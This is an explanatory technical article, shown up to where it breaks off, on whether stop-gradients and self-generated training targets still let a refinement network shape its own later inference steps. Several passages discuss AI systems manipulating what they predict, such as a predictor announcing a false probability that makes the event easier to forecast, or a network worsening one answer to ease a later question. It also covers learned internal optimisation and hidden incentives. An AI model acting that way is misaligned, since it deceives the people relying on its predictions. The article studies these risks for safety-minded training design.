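# Stop-gradients and self-generated targets: whether a network can still shape its own inference process

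## Background: refinement steps, stop-gradients and where targets come from

A stop-gradient is an operation used in training neural networks. It leaves a number unchanged while the network computes its answer, but treats that number as a constant when the training software works out how to adjust the network. Engineers often place stop-gradients inside networks that reach an answer in several steps, so that each step trains more or less on its own. Some AI safety researchers value this separation because they want to keep a network from learning to set up its early steps to benefit its later ones, and a stop-gradient looks like a simple way to do that. It is less clear that the separation holds when a step learns to match one of the network's own later outputs, as happens in several common training methods.

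### Networks that refine an answer

Many neural networks go from input to answer in a single pass. A refinement network makes a first attempt and then applies the same operation to it again and again. Write $x$ for the problem, say an unsolved Sudoku, and $z_0$ for a starting state, which may be blank or random. The network then computes

$$z_k = f_\theta(z_{k-1}; x), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

and reads its answer off $z_K$. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and every step uses the same ones. Each intermediate result $z_k$ is an *iterate*. An iterate can be a full draft of the answer, or a long list of numbers that means nothing until another part of the network decodes it.

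The *inference landscape* describes where the refinement steps lead from each state and where they settle. We can picture the possible states as points on hilly ground, and refinement as a ball rolling step by step until it rests in a hollow. For a given Sudoku, one hollow might be the solved grid, and another might be a grid with two wrong digits that further steps no longer change.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, train a network to compute a height, which they call an energy, for every state, and each refinement step moves the state a short way downhill. Most refinement networks compute no such height, so the landscape is only a metaphor for them, though their steps may still settle. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, use "attractor landscape" to mean the collection of stable outcomes that the steps can end in. *Are Your Reasoning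 Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network, as having several resting states, some of them false solutions, and as sticking to the first one it meets.

Since the landscape depends on $\theta$, all training changes it somehow. *Landscape shaping* is a narrower thing: training that changes early steps or intermediate states because of their effect on later steps. (Huang and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a deliberate aim of theirs, which is to make correct answers stable and easy to reach. That is a description of the result they want, whereas the narrower sense concerns the reason an early step changes.)

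### Training through all the steps

That reason lies in the gradient. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and training moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Because $\theta$ acts at every step of a refinement network, the gradient is a sum with one term per step. If the loss $\ell$ depends only on the final iterate, the chain rule of calculus gives step 1 the term

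$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_K}\,\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial z_{K-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial \theta}.$$

Read from right to left, the product traces how the parameters affect $z_1$, which affects $z_2$, and so on up to the loss. It gives step 1's share of the credit or blame for the result at step $K$, but doesn't measure whether $z_1$ was a good draft. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a network trained this way, with the loss backpropagated through the whole sequence of refinements.

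Often every step has a loss of its own, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_K$, and then the contribution of step $i$ splits in two:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j ,$$

where $\theta_i$ means the parameters as step $i$ uses them. The first part improves step $i$'s own output. The sum after it improves what step $i$ leaves behind for later steps. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the split this way for language models, where the "steps" are successive positions in a text. The idea goes back at least to Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, who named the behaviour that the later-loss terms encourage "pre-caching": computing something now that is useless now and useful later.

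Wu and colleagues also named a rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which an early step does only what its own task requires, but its output happens to be useful to later steps. So a helpful early iterate is not, by itself, evidence of landscape shaping. We also need evidence that training adjusted the iterate to help later steps.

A network with one parameter is enough to see the difference. Let each step multiply the state by $\theta$, starting from $z_0 = 1$, and let $\theta = 2$. Then $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 4$. Suppose both steps should output 3, and each has a loss of half its squared error. Step 1 is too low by 1 and step 2 too high by 1. Three numbers make up the gradient:

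- Step 1's own loss has derivative −1, which on its own would raise $\theta$.
- Step 2's loss contributes +2 through step 2's own multiplication.
- Step 2's loss contributes another +2 through step 1, because a smaller $z_1$ would have made $z_2$ smaller.

The total is +3, so training lowers $\theta$. Based on its own output alone, step 1 has a derivative of −1, which would move it up. Including its effect on step 2 changes the derivative to +1, so training pushes step 1 down, further from its own target, which is a minimal example of landscape shaping.

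This is harmless in a two-step multiplication. The safety worry is that in large networks, the most effective way to prepare for later steps might be some form of planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a network that runs its own internal search, scoring options by an objective that no programmer wrote down. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose LawZero's Scientist AI as a predictor without goals. They see a similar risk of unspecified goal-directed behaviour wherever training optimizes for downstream outcomes.

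### Detaching the steps

The proposed remedy has two parts. Put a stop-gradient on the input of every step, which engineers call detaching it, and give every step a local target so that it still has something to learn from. In symbols, the refinement rule during training becomes

$$z_k = f_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(z_{k-1}); x),$$

with $\mathrm{sg}$ for stop-gradient. The documentation of JAX, a widely used programming library for machine learning, defines the operation as the identity function, except that differentiation treats its output as a constant. The derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6. Wrap the $x$ in a stop-gradient and, as an example from JAX shows, the square is still 9 but the derivative is 0.

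Detaching the input of step 2 in the one-parameter network leaves the iterates at 2 and 4. Step 1's own loss still contributes −1 to the gradient, and step 2's loss still contributes +2 through step 2's own multiplication. The +2 that ran back through step 1 is gone, so the total falls from +3 to +1 and no longer includes step 1's effect on step 2's loss.

Both steps share the parameter $\theta$, so when step 2's loss lowers $\theta$ through the remaining +2, it also lowers $z_1$. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, name all three contributions, again for language models. Relative to $z_1$, the −1 is direct, the +2 that passes through $z_1$ is pre-cached, and the +2 that bypasses $z_1$ is shared. Stop-gradients remove only the pre-cached part. Step 2's loss can still change step 1's behavior through the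 shared weights, but the size and direction of that change no longer depend on whether it makes step 1 more useful to step 2.

Designers of networks that refine their state in steps usually stop the gradient between steps for practical reasons rather than for safety. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two: differentiating through a long chain takes memory and time that grow with the number of steps, and the long product of derivatives tends to vanish or explode. Later losses then give earlier states no learning signal, which the paper regards as a handicap because the network has to find a useful sequence of computations from local corrections alone. Safety researchers value stop-gradients because they remove this signal. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a question-answering system whose report comes out of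 a search. Its training grades the network on accuracy alone, provided that no gradient runs back through the choice of where the search settled.

Detaching can also be partial. Chen and colleagues divide refinement into segments, detach the state between one segment and the next, and let gradients flow through the last few steps of each segment. Among those last few steps, an earlier step still gets credit for its effect on later ones. A network that its designers describe as "detached" may therefore be detached only at intervals, and what stop-gradients prevent depends on where they are placed.

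### Where a step's target comes from

The simplest source of a local target is data. Suleymanzade and colleagues compare the prediction at every step with the correct solution to the puzzle. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same, and presents this as what makes detached training possible, since it gives every update direct supervision. Another source is a frozen teacher, a trained model whose parameters stay fixed while the new network learns from its outputs. Data and frozen teachers both supply *external targets*, which are targets that the network being trained cannot change.

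Often neither is available, because datasets seldom include good intermediate states and there may be no teacher better than the network being trained. But the network always has its own later iterates. If refinement works, $z_5$ should be better than $z_1$, so we can train step 1 to produce what the network now reaches only after five steps. A target computed from the network's own current or recent outputs is called a *self-generated target*, or a bootstrapped target.

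A common variant computes the target with a delayed copy of the network, whose parameters are an older snapshot or a running average. The copy is fixed at any given moment, like a frozen teacher, but it is repeatedly updated from the network, so its outputs follow the network's with a delay. A copy counts as external only if it is never updated.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) lists several families of methods in which "a model is supervised in terms of itself". They include temporal-difference learning, where a network learns to predict a long-run outcome by matching the prediction it makes one step later; consistency models, which learn to jump from random noise to a finished image; and self-distillation, where a network learns to match outputs of itself or of a recent copy. *Drift-React* (2026), a method for generating the pathways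 of chemical reactions, trains a network towards its own present output plus a correction, so the target need not come from a later step.

In all of these, the stop-gradient is on the target, where it has a different effect than on a step's input. If step 1 of the one-parameter network aims at $z_2$, currently 4, instead of the external value 3, its loss is $\tfrac12(z_1 - z_2)^2 = \tfrac12(\theta - \theta^2)^2$. Without a stop-gradient, the derivative is +6, so training lowers $\theta$, which closes the gap because the target falls faster than the prediction. With a stop-gradient on $z_2$, the loss has the same value but the derivative is −2, so training raises $\theta$ to bring the prediction up to the target.

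JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* tutorial works through a temporal-difference learning example with three parameters. The update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with a stop-gradient on the target and (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without it. Removing the stop-gradient moves the first parameter the wrong way and the second only half as far.

An update that differentiates only some occurrences of the network is a *semi-gradient*. Shen and colleagues write the loss as a function of two copies of the parameters, $\mathcal{O}[\Theta_1, \Theta_2]$, where $\Theta_1$ marks the occurrences outside stop-gradients and $\Theta_2$ those inside. The semi-gradient is the derivative with respect to $\Theta_1$ only, evaluated with both copies set to the current $\theta$. In the example, $\mathcal{O}[\Theta_1, \Theta_2] = \tfrac12(\Theta_1 - \Theta_2^2)^2$, whose derivative with respect to $\Theta_1$ is $\Theta_1 - \Theta_2^2$, or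 −2 when both copies equal 2. With more than one parameter, a semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any loss, so training may not be descent on a loss surface.

The stop-gradient keeps $\Theta_2$ out of the derivative, but after each update the new parameters still go into both slots. If a small step on the self-generated loss alone raises $\theta$ from 2 to 2.1, the prediction $z_1$ rises to 2.1, and the target, which the derivative treated as fixed at 4, rises to 4.41. An external target of 3 would stay at 3. With a delayed copy, the same shift happens some updates later.

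So a detached step with a self-generated target learns to match something that later steps produce and that keeps changing as the network trains. No single update gives the early step credit for its effect on the later steps. It is an open question whether many updates together can do so, with information about the later steps reaching the early ones through the targets, and whether that would amount to landscape shaping.

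## The argument: how a detached target can carry information backwards

Temporal-difference (TD) learning shows the mechanism most clearly, because information about distant outcomes reaches earlier states only through the learner's own later predictions, one neighbouring state at a time.

### Three states and one outcome

Suppose a process always passes through state A, then B, then C, and ends with an outcome of 1. The learner keeps one number per state, which is its prediction of the outcome from there. Call these values $V(A)$, $V(B)$ and $V(C)$, and start them all at 0. The target for C is the outcome itself. The target for B is $V(C)$ and the target for A is $V(B)$, both behind a stop-gradient, so the loss at A is

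$$\tfrac12\big(V(A) - \mathrm{sg}(V(B))\big)^2$$

and an update on it changes only $V(A)$. With a learning rate of 1, each update replaces a value by its target. One sweep updates A, B and C in that order.

| After sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first sweep only C changes, because A and B copy zeros. B copies the 1 from C in the second sweep, and A copies it from B in the third. After that nothing changes. The training software never computed a derivative that crossed from one state to another, yet $V(A)$ now depends on an outcome three steps away. If the outcome switched to 0, that change would also take three sweeps to reach A. With a learning rate of one half, the 1 spreads more slowly, and $V(A)$ is only 0.125 after three sweeps.

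This also applies outside TD learning. The target operator is the rule that turns the current network into its targets. Shen and colleagues point out that a full-size semi-gradient step on such a target is equivalent to applying the target operator once. Each row of the table is the operator applied to the row above, and the last row is a fixed point because it already matches its own targets. Theorems guarantee that suitable operators have only one fixed point. The stop-gradient does not obstruct this process. Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, note that most TD methods use semi-gradient updates because they learn faster that way.

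Applied to a refinement network, the argument runs as follows.

1. The last step has an external target, so training makes its output depend on the correct answer.
2. Each earlier step has a target computed from a later step's output.
3. Every update moves the earlier step towards the current value of that target.
4. The targets change as the later steps learn, and the earlier steps follow them.
5. After enough updates, what step 1 has learned depends on what happens at step $K$, even though every single update was local.

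The table supports the argument this far. But the process in the example goes on to B and C whatever $V(A)$ is, so nothing in it can count as landscape shaping. Whether the argument extends further depends on whether the target is a value to match, a score to choose by, or a predicted gradient.

### Values to match

Consistency training and most self-distillation train step 1 to match the output of a later step. The early output influences that target because $z_1$ is also the input to step 2.

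Suppose the state is a single number, the correct answer is 3, and the later steps are fixed and turn $z_1$ into a final output of $2.5 + 0.5\,z_1$. If $z_1 = 2$, the output is 3.5. The output would be correct if $z_1$ were 1. Backpropagating half the squared final error gives $z_1$ a derivative of $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$, which lowers it towards 1. Training $z_1$ to match the detached output instead gives a derivative of $2 - 3.5 = -1.5$, which raises it. As $z_1$ rises, the output rises half as fast, until both reach 5. At that point $z_1$ equals the final output, but the output's error has grown from 0.5 to 2.

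In a real network, the later steps would also be learning. An external target on the last step would pull the final output back to 3, and $z_1$ would follow. By matching its target, step 1 would learn a good draft of the answer from the end of the process. But training would never compare possible first states by how well the later steps do from each, so it would not select them for their effect on the final output.

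### Scores to choose by

Now suppose step 1 can produce either of two states, a or b. The later steps finish with an error of 0.1 if they start from a and 0.4 if they start from b. The data supply a local target that b matches exactly and a misses by 0.2. With detached inputs and only this local target, step 1 learns to produce b.

A second network, the critic, can be trained as in the A-B-C example to estimate the final error from any intermediate state. Its target at the last state is the actual final error. At every earlier state, its target is its own estimate one step later, behind a stop-gradient. The estimates settle at 0.1 for a and 0.4 for b. If step 1's loss is now its local error plus the critic's estimate, the loss is 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so step 1 learns to produce a. Step 1 becomes less accurate locally because the later steps do better from a. This is landscape shaping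 in the full sense, even though no gradient has run from the final error back to step 1.

Q-learning includes the choice of action in its target. It learns a score for each action in each state, and the target for a score is the immediate reward plus the highest score available in the next state. In Shen and colleagues' template, this differs from TD prediction only by the maximum over next actions. If state C has a second exit with an outcome of 5 that the process never takes, TD prediction will still predict 1. Once Q-learning has tried that exit, it will pass a score of 5 back to A, and a system that acts on its scores will move toward the exit.

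A detached critic is an imperfect substitute for the full gradient. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies methods in which an actor produces actions and a critic scores them, and identifies the exact adjustment that would turn the actor's update into the true gradient of total reward. The gap makes the actor's update less accurate, but the actor still learns to act for the sake of later reward.

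Designers can also introduce a score without thinking of it as a critic. Suppose they sample ten first drafts, keep the one from which the network predicts the smallest final error, and train step 1 to reproduce it. The loss looks like ordinary matching, but they have already used the predicted error to choose the target.

### Predicted gradients and later versions of the learner

When the state is a long list of numbers, step 1 needs a direction in which to change it. One way is to differentiate the critic's estimate with respect to the state, which sends the derivative through the critic but not through the later steps. Another is to predict the derivative itself. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) does this with a temporal-difference method that learns the gradient of a value function, alongside separate networks for the value and for the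 choice of action.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, apply the idea to neural networks in general. Their motive was speed: ordinary backpropagation makes each part of a network wait until everything after it has run. A small auxiliary network looks at the state $z_k$ and outputs $\hat g_k$, its prediction of how the later losses would change if $z_k$ changed. This is a synthetic gradient, and step $k$ trains on it straight away. In its simplest form, the target for the prediction is

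$$\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} + \hat g_{k+1}\,\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}\right).$$

The first term corresponds to the immediate reward in TD learning, and the second to the next state's value. If the predictions match their targets at every step, we can substitute each target into the one before it. This gives the sum of the effects of $z_k$ on all later losses, which is what detaching had removed.

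In the one-parameter network of the previous section, detaching removed the +2 gradient term that flowed back through step 1. A correct synthetic gradient at $z_1$ is step 2's error times $\theta$, or $(4 - 3) \times 2 = 2$. Multiplying this by the derivative of $z_1$ with respect to $\theta$, which is 1, restores the +2.

Jaderberg and colleagues showed that a predicted gradient can train one network to send useful information to another when the real gradient between them is cut. Network A read a stream of handwritten digits and had to report every four steps how many were odd. Network B ran only every four steps, took a message from A as its input, and had to count the 3s over the last sixteen digits. When the researchers cut the gradient between the networks, nothing trained A to send information about 3s, and B performed poorly. When they replaced the missing gradient with a prediction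 of it, called a synthetic gradient, A learned to send a useful message, and B reached about the same accuracy as when both networks were trained end to end.

They also measured how far back the effect reaches. In a task where a network reads a sequence and repeats it several times, a network that backpropagated through only three steps at a time could handle episodes of 5 steps. Adding synthetic gradients at the boundaries between these three-step segments raised this to 33, and also training the network to predict future synthetic gradients raised it to 59.

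*BP(λ)* (Pemberton and Costa, 2024) removed the remaining backpropagation through time. Its setting λ controls how heavily the predictor relies on its own later predictions. At λ = 0 it relies on them completely, and the A-B-C pattern appears. In a ten-step task with an error only at the end, the predictor had to get the late gradients right before it could learn the early ones. At λ = 1 a later loss can correct past predictions directly, using a running record of how they depended on the predictor's parameters. With a small enough learning rate, the predictor then learns the true gradient through time, although the algorithm only computes derivatives between adjacent steps.

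The gains in Pemberton and Costa's experiments were large. On a toy memory task, networks with no signal from future losses solved sequences of 4 steps on average, compared with 16 for λ = 0 and 90 for λ = 1. On handwritten digits presented row by row, accuracy was 64.1% without the signal, 69.6% with λ = 0 and 90.6% with λ = 1. The predictions were less accurate while the main network was learning, because its changes kept moving the target. There was no meaningful gain on a task with randomly generated inputs, where the present state is of little use for predicting future errors.

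Recovering the gradient in principle also doesn't guarantee that training produces the same network. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) proved that training converges for linear and deep linear models, but found that synthetic gradients led to drastically different layer representations on practical problems. Synthetic gradients also have to be added deliberately, because they require a predictor, and the target above needs the derivative of each step with respect to its input, which a fully detached network doesn't compute. They are therefore proof that detached targets can carry the full signal, but only weak evidence that an ordinary bootstrapped loss does.

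A detached target can also come from a later version of the learner. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) train a learning rule, meaning the settings that govern how another network learns. The standard method lets the network take $K$ updates, measures its performance, and backpropagates through all $K$ to improve the rule, so it ignores effects that appear after update $K$. Their method runs the network for more updates under the same rule, takes one final ordinary gradient step on the real objective, and uses the result as a fixed target for the network at update $K$. The rule can then learn from the results of the additional updates even though no gradient passes through them.

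On 57 Atari games, the standard method reached a median score of about 350% of human level. The bootstrapped version reached about 520% with a target one step ahead and about 610% with a target four steps ahead. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the total improvement to the longer look ahead, which gives the target information from further in the future, and the rest to changes in the optimizer and in how they measured distance from the target.

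The method of Flennerhag and colleagues uses a matching loss, and it shows that the form of such a loss does little to determine what information it passes back. At the earlier state $z_1 = 2$, the full gradient of the final error was +0.25. If the target is set to $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$ and detached, half the squared distance to it has a derivative of $2 - 1.75 = +0.25$, which is the full gradient again. Flennerhag and colleagues derive this result in general form and show that the standard method is a special case of theirs. The same line of code can therefore pass back a prediction of where the later steps end up or, if the target has already been shifted towards a better result, a preference for that result.

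They also report that training can degenerate when every step towards the target comes from the learned rule, with no final step on the real objective. The A-B-C example shows why the chain needs a signal from outside. If C copies A instead of learning from the outcome that follows it, and all three start at zero, they already match each other and training has nothing to correct.

### Other channels

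Even without a score or a predicted gradient, early and late steps can affect each other through routes that a stop-gradient leaves open.

One way a detached target can carry information backwards is through shared weights. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, considers a network that could answer one question slightly worse to make a later question easier. The gradient from the later question strengthens the weights that exploited the easier question, not the weights that made it easier, and the gradient from the earlier question penalises the worse answer. Manipulation can still take hold if the same weights happen to both make the later question easier and exploit it. Demski thinks this is fragile, since other weights can exploit the easier question without making the earlier answer worse, and will tend to displace the manipulative ones. Refinement networks apply the same parameters at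 every step, which makes an overlap more likely than in Demski's case, but a large network can still use different weights for early and late states.

Another is the set of states on which the later steps train. If step 1 begins to produce Sudoku grids with the top row filled in, step 2 practises mostly on such grids. These grids become good starting points because the network visits them. This alters the inference landscape, but it is not landscape shaping in the narrow sense, because the later steps have adapted to the earlier one. A critic would give familiar states better scores, and step 1 would then favour them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) study more generally how learners' behaviour changes their later inputs. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and warn that a change to the training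 set-up can reveal it.

Selection between training runs is such a change. Suppose a researcher trains twenty fully detached networks from different random starts and keeps the one with the lowest final error. If step 1 happens to suit the later steps unusually well in one run, that run is more likely to be kept. The pressure is weak, since picking one run in twenty supplies a little over four bits of information, but it grows when the selection repeats. Population-based training repeats it by copying the better runs and altering the copies, and it has revealed hidden incentives in constructed tests. To guard against this route, Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between saved versions of their predictor by the consequences of deploying them.

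### Predicting the end and optimising for it

The main reply to the argument is that passing back a prediction is different from optimising for what it predicts. A system can forecast the effects of its own outputs without choosing those outputs for their effects, and Bengio and colleagues rest much of their case on this distinction. The reply is plainly correct in the A-B-C example. It is less obviously correct when a prediction influences the thing it predicts, as every early iterate does.

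*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) analyses that case for an AI system that announces the probability of an event. Suppose announcing $p$ makes the event's actual probability $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$, and the system is scored by its expected squared error. The only accurate announcement is 0.6, since $f(0.6) = 0.6$, and its expected error is 0.24. Announcing 1 makes the actual probability 0.8 and lowers the expected error to 0.20. This false announcement scores better because it makes the event easier to predict, and training that differentiates through $f$ will lead the system to make it.

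With a stop-gradient in front of $f(p)$, training compares the announcement only with the probability it currently produces. Full-size updates move an announcement of 1 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, approaching 0.6. The advantage of announcing 1 is not part of the update. Treutlein and Hudson show that, under the usual kind of scoring rule, only accurate announcements like 0.6 are optimal when $f(p)$ is held fixed.

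But they also describe a learner that tries announcements at random, records the error for each and then picks the one with the lowest. The recorded error settles at 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.20 for announcing 1, so the learner announces 1. No gradient runs through $f$ here either. The reply therefore holds when the target is a value to match, as long as that value is simply what follows from the current output and nothing else in training selects on the result. It fails when the target is a score used to choose between outputs, or a predicted gradient, which is meant to reproduce the optimisation that the stop-gradient removed. It can also stop holding for a critic that only predicts, if another part of the training procedure starts using the critic's estimates to choose states.

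Where the reply does hold, it leaves open which self-consistent prediction the training will reach. A bank run forecast of either 5% or 95% might prove accurate. According to Treutlein and Hudson, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which of these fixed points training reaches, and they consider this safer than having the system optimise the choice. They still think the safest predictors are those that only predict things they cannot influence. A refinement network can't meet that standard for its own later steps, because its early iterates are meant to influence them.

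## Mathematical results: where detached training ends up

Training towards a self-generated target can stop only where the network already matches the targets computed from it. If the data alone determine where training ends, the network cannot shape the landscape to suit its later steps. Otherwise, some other factor must also affect the outcome, and we would like to identify it.

### Where the updates stop

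Let $f$ be the function that the network computes, $x$ its input, and $y$ a label from the data, such as a reward. Shen and colleagues study losses of the form

$$\mathcal{L}[f] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\| f(x) - \mathrm{sg}\big(T[f, y](x)\big) \big\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data and $T$ is the target operator. Their theorem has two main conditions. The trained function may appear only once outside the stop-gradient, and the target must be affine in the label, which means that it has the form $a[f] + B[f]\,y$. Both $a$ and $B$ may depend on $f$.

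The affine form lets noise in the labels average out: the average of the targets equals the target computed from the average label. Write $T[f]$ for this averaged target. To find where training stops, change $f$ slightly in some direction $h$ while holding the target still, as the stop-gradient requires. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - T[f](x))\cdot h(x)\big].$$

Training stops only if this rate is zero for every $h$. If $f$ and $T[f]$ differed at an input the data cover, an $h$ concentrated around that input would make the rate nonzero. Training therefore stops exactly where $f = T[f]$, at the fixed points of the target operator.

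The same calculation shows that the semi-gradient is $f - T[f]$, so a step of size 1 gives

$$f \;\leftarrow\; f - (f - T[f]) = T[f],$$

which is fixed-point iteration, as in the A-B-C table.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that training reaches it. In the one-parameter network, step 1 outputs $\theta$ and is trained to match step 2's output, $\theta^2$. The fixed points are 0 and 1. From $\theta = 0.5$, small updates lower $\theta$ towards 0, where the network outputs 0 at every step. From $\theta = 2$, updates raise $\theta$ without limit, because the target grows faster than the prediction.

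### Values and scores

TD(0), the basic one-step form of TD learning, fits the template with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training stops where

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s') \mid s\big],$$

known as the Bellman equation. Only one bounded function solves it. Suppose two solutions differed by at most $d$ at any state. Their targets would then differ by at most $\gamma d$, but each solution equals its own targets, so $d$ could be no larger than $\gamma d$ and must be zero. In Q-learning, the highest score available in the next state replaces $V(s')$. Taking a maximum cannot enlarge the difference between two sets of scores, so the argument still works and there is again one fixed point. These uniqueness results are decades old, and Shen and colleagues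 claim no credit for them.

Removing the stop-gradient can change the predictions that training settles on. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always ends with an outcome of 1, C always ends with 0, and there is no discounting. Detached training settles on the correct predictions: 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the updates also differentiate the targets, A's loss pulls the predictions for B and C towards A's, and the total squared error is lowest at 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The predictions for B and C are then wrong, but the total loss is half that of the correct predictions because A's target varies less.

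Without a stop-gradient, training makes later predictions worse so that an earlier one is easier to match, which is the reverse of landscape shaping. Baird proposed a full-gradient alternative to TD learning in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this method is guaranteed to converge, but to a different fixed point than TD learning.

### Flow maps

Image generators are a less familiar case. Training mixes random noise $x_0$ with a real image $x_1$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Many pairs pass near the same mixture $x$ at time $t$, and the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over those pairs is the velocity $v(t, x)$. Starting from fresh noise and following the velocity in many small steps produces a new image.

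A flow map replaces the small steps with a jump. Given a point $x$ at time $t$, it outputs the point $F(t, u, x)$ that the path reaches at a later time $u$. Shen and colleagues write it as $F(t,u,x) = x + (u-t)f(t,u,x)$, so that $f$ is the average velocity over the jump. MeanFlow, one method for learning such maps, trains $f$ towards the detached target

$$(x_1 - x_0) + (u-t)\big(\partial_t f + \partial_x f\,(x_1 - x_0)\big).$$

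The derivatives of $f$ measure how the network's output would change if the jump began slightly later and further along. MeanFlow therefore resembles TD learning in that its target combines a short stretch of motion taken from data with the network's own prediction of the rest.

At a fixed point, $F$ satisfies $\partial_t F + (\partial_x F)\,v = 0$, which means that starting a moment later on the same path doesn't change where the jump lands. The network's prediction of where a true path will be at time $u$ therefore stays the same along the path from time $t$ to time $u$. At time $u$ itself, the jump has no length and must land where it starts, so the prediction is correct at $u$ and so at every earlier time on the path. The true flow map is thus the only stationary point of MeanFlow with its stop-gradient.

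Training loses this property if the stop-gradient is removed. Single samples of $x_1 - x_0$ scatter around the velocity, and the stop-gradient lets this scatter average out of the update. Without it, the loss also contains the square of the scatter, multiplied by how strongly $F$ stretches small differences between its inputs, and the full gradient reduces that stretching. The network makes its target less noisy but ends up wrong, much as happened with B and C.

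Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of the stop-gradient in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, using one-dimensional data with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The updates lead to exactly those values with the stop-gradient, but to a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.41 without it. A generator trained without the stop-gradient would therefore produce less than half the correct spread.

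Shen and colleagues stress that the problem lies in the simplified objective, which uses a sampled velocity instead of the true average, and that the full gradient of a correctly specified loss is sound. A stop-gradient doesn't fix every loss, either. Goldstein and colleagues use one in their method, SGFlow, and explain that it works there because the detached velocity estimate also appears outside the stop-gradient, where the data can correct it.

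Two other objectives, from *How to build a consistency model* (2025), show what happens without that correction. Eulerian self-distillation (ESD) checks how a jump changes with its starting time, and Lagrangian self-distillation (LSD) checks how it changes with its end time. Both compare the jump with the network's own velocity, $f(t,t,x)$, instead of one from the data. With the stop-gradients that Shen and colleagues recommend, the self-distillation term produces no update whenever the network's jumps agree with its own velocity. A network that outputs $f = 0$ everywhere meets this condition, but it leaves noise unchanged.

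To rule out such solutions, both methods add an ordinary loss that trains $f(t,t,x)$ to match $x_1 - x_0$. Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is then the only stationary point, so an external target for zero-length jumps is enough to determine every longer jump. They also prove that the updates from the two terms cannot cancel each other at a wrong answer.

### Updates that descend no loss

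Training with detached targets can raise the total loss, so the usual way of predicting what training will do, which is to ask what would lower the loss, can give the wrong answer. For example, if a network starts with predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 for A, B and C, detached training moves it to the correct predictions and doubles the total loss in the process.

The updates are not the gradient of any smooth loss. If the updates to two numbers $a$ and $b$ followed the gradient of one smooth loss, changing $b$ would affect the update to $a$ exactly as much as changing $a$ would affect the update to $b$, because the same mixed second derivative determines both effects. In the process that always runs from A through B to C, the update to $V(A)$ is $V(B) - V(A)$, so raising $V(B)$ by 0.1 raises that update by 0.1. But the update to $V(B)$ is $V(C) - V(B)$, which doesn't depend on $V(A)$.

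Shen and colleagues apply the same test to MeanFlow, a variant called improved MeanFlow, and their versions of ESD and LSD, and all four fail. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about stop-gradients in methods that learn image features.

Gradient descent with small enough steps cannot cycle, because each step lowers the loss. Updates that don't follow the gradient of any loss may circle a fixed point forever or move away from it, so finding the fixed points does not show that training will reach one.

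It also weakens the argument that training will find landscape shaping because shaping would lower the loss. With a detached target, training may not find shaping even if it would lower the loss. We also can't rule shaping out by showing that it would raise the loss.

### How the learned map approaches the true one

For flow maps, there is an exact answer to whether training arrives. Shen and colleagues consider training in infinitely small steps, with $\tau$ measuring how long it has run. Let $F_0$ be the untrained map and $F^*$ the true one. Under MeanFlow, the learned map at training time $\tau$ is

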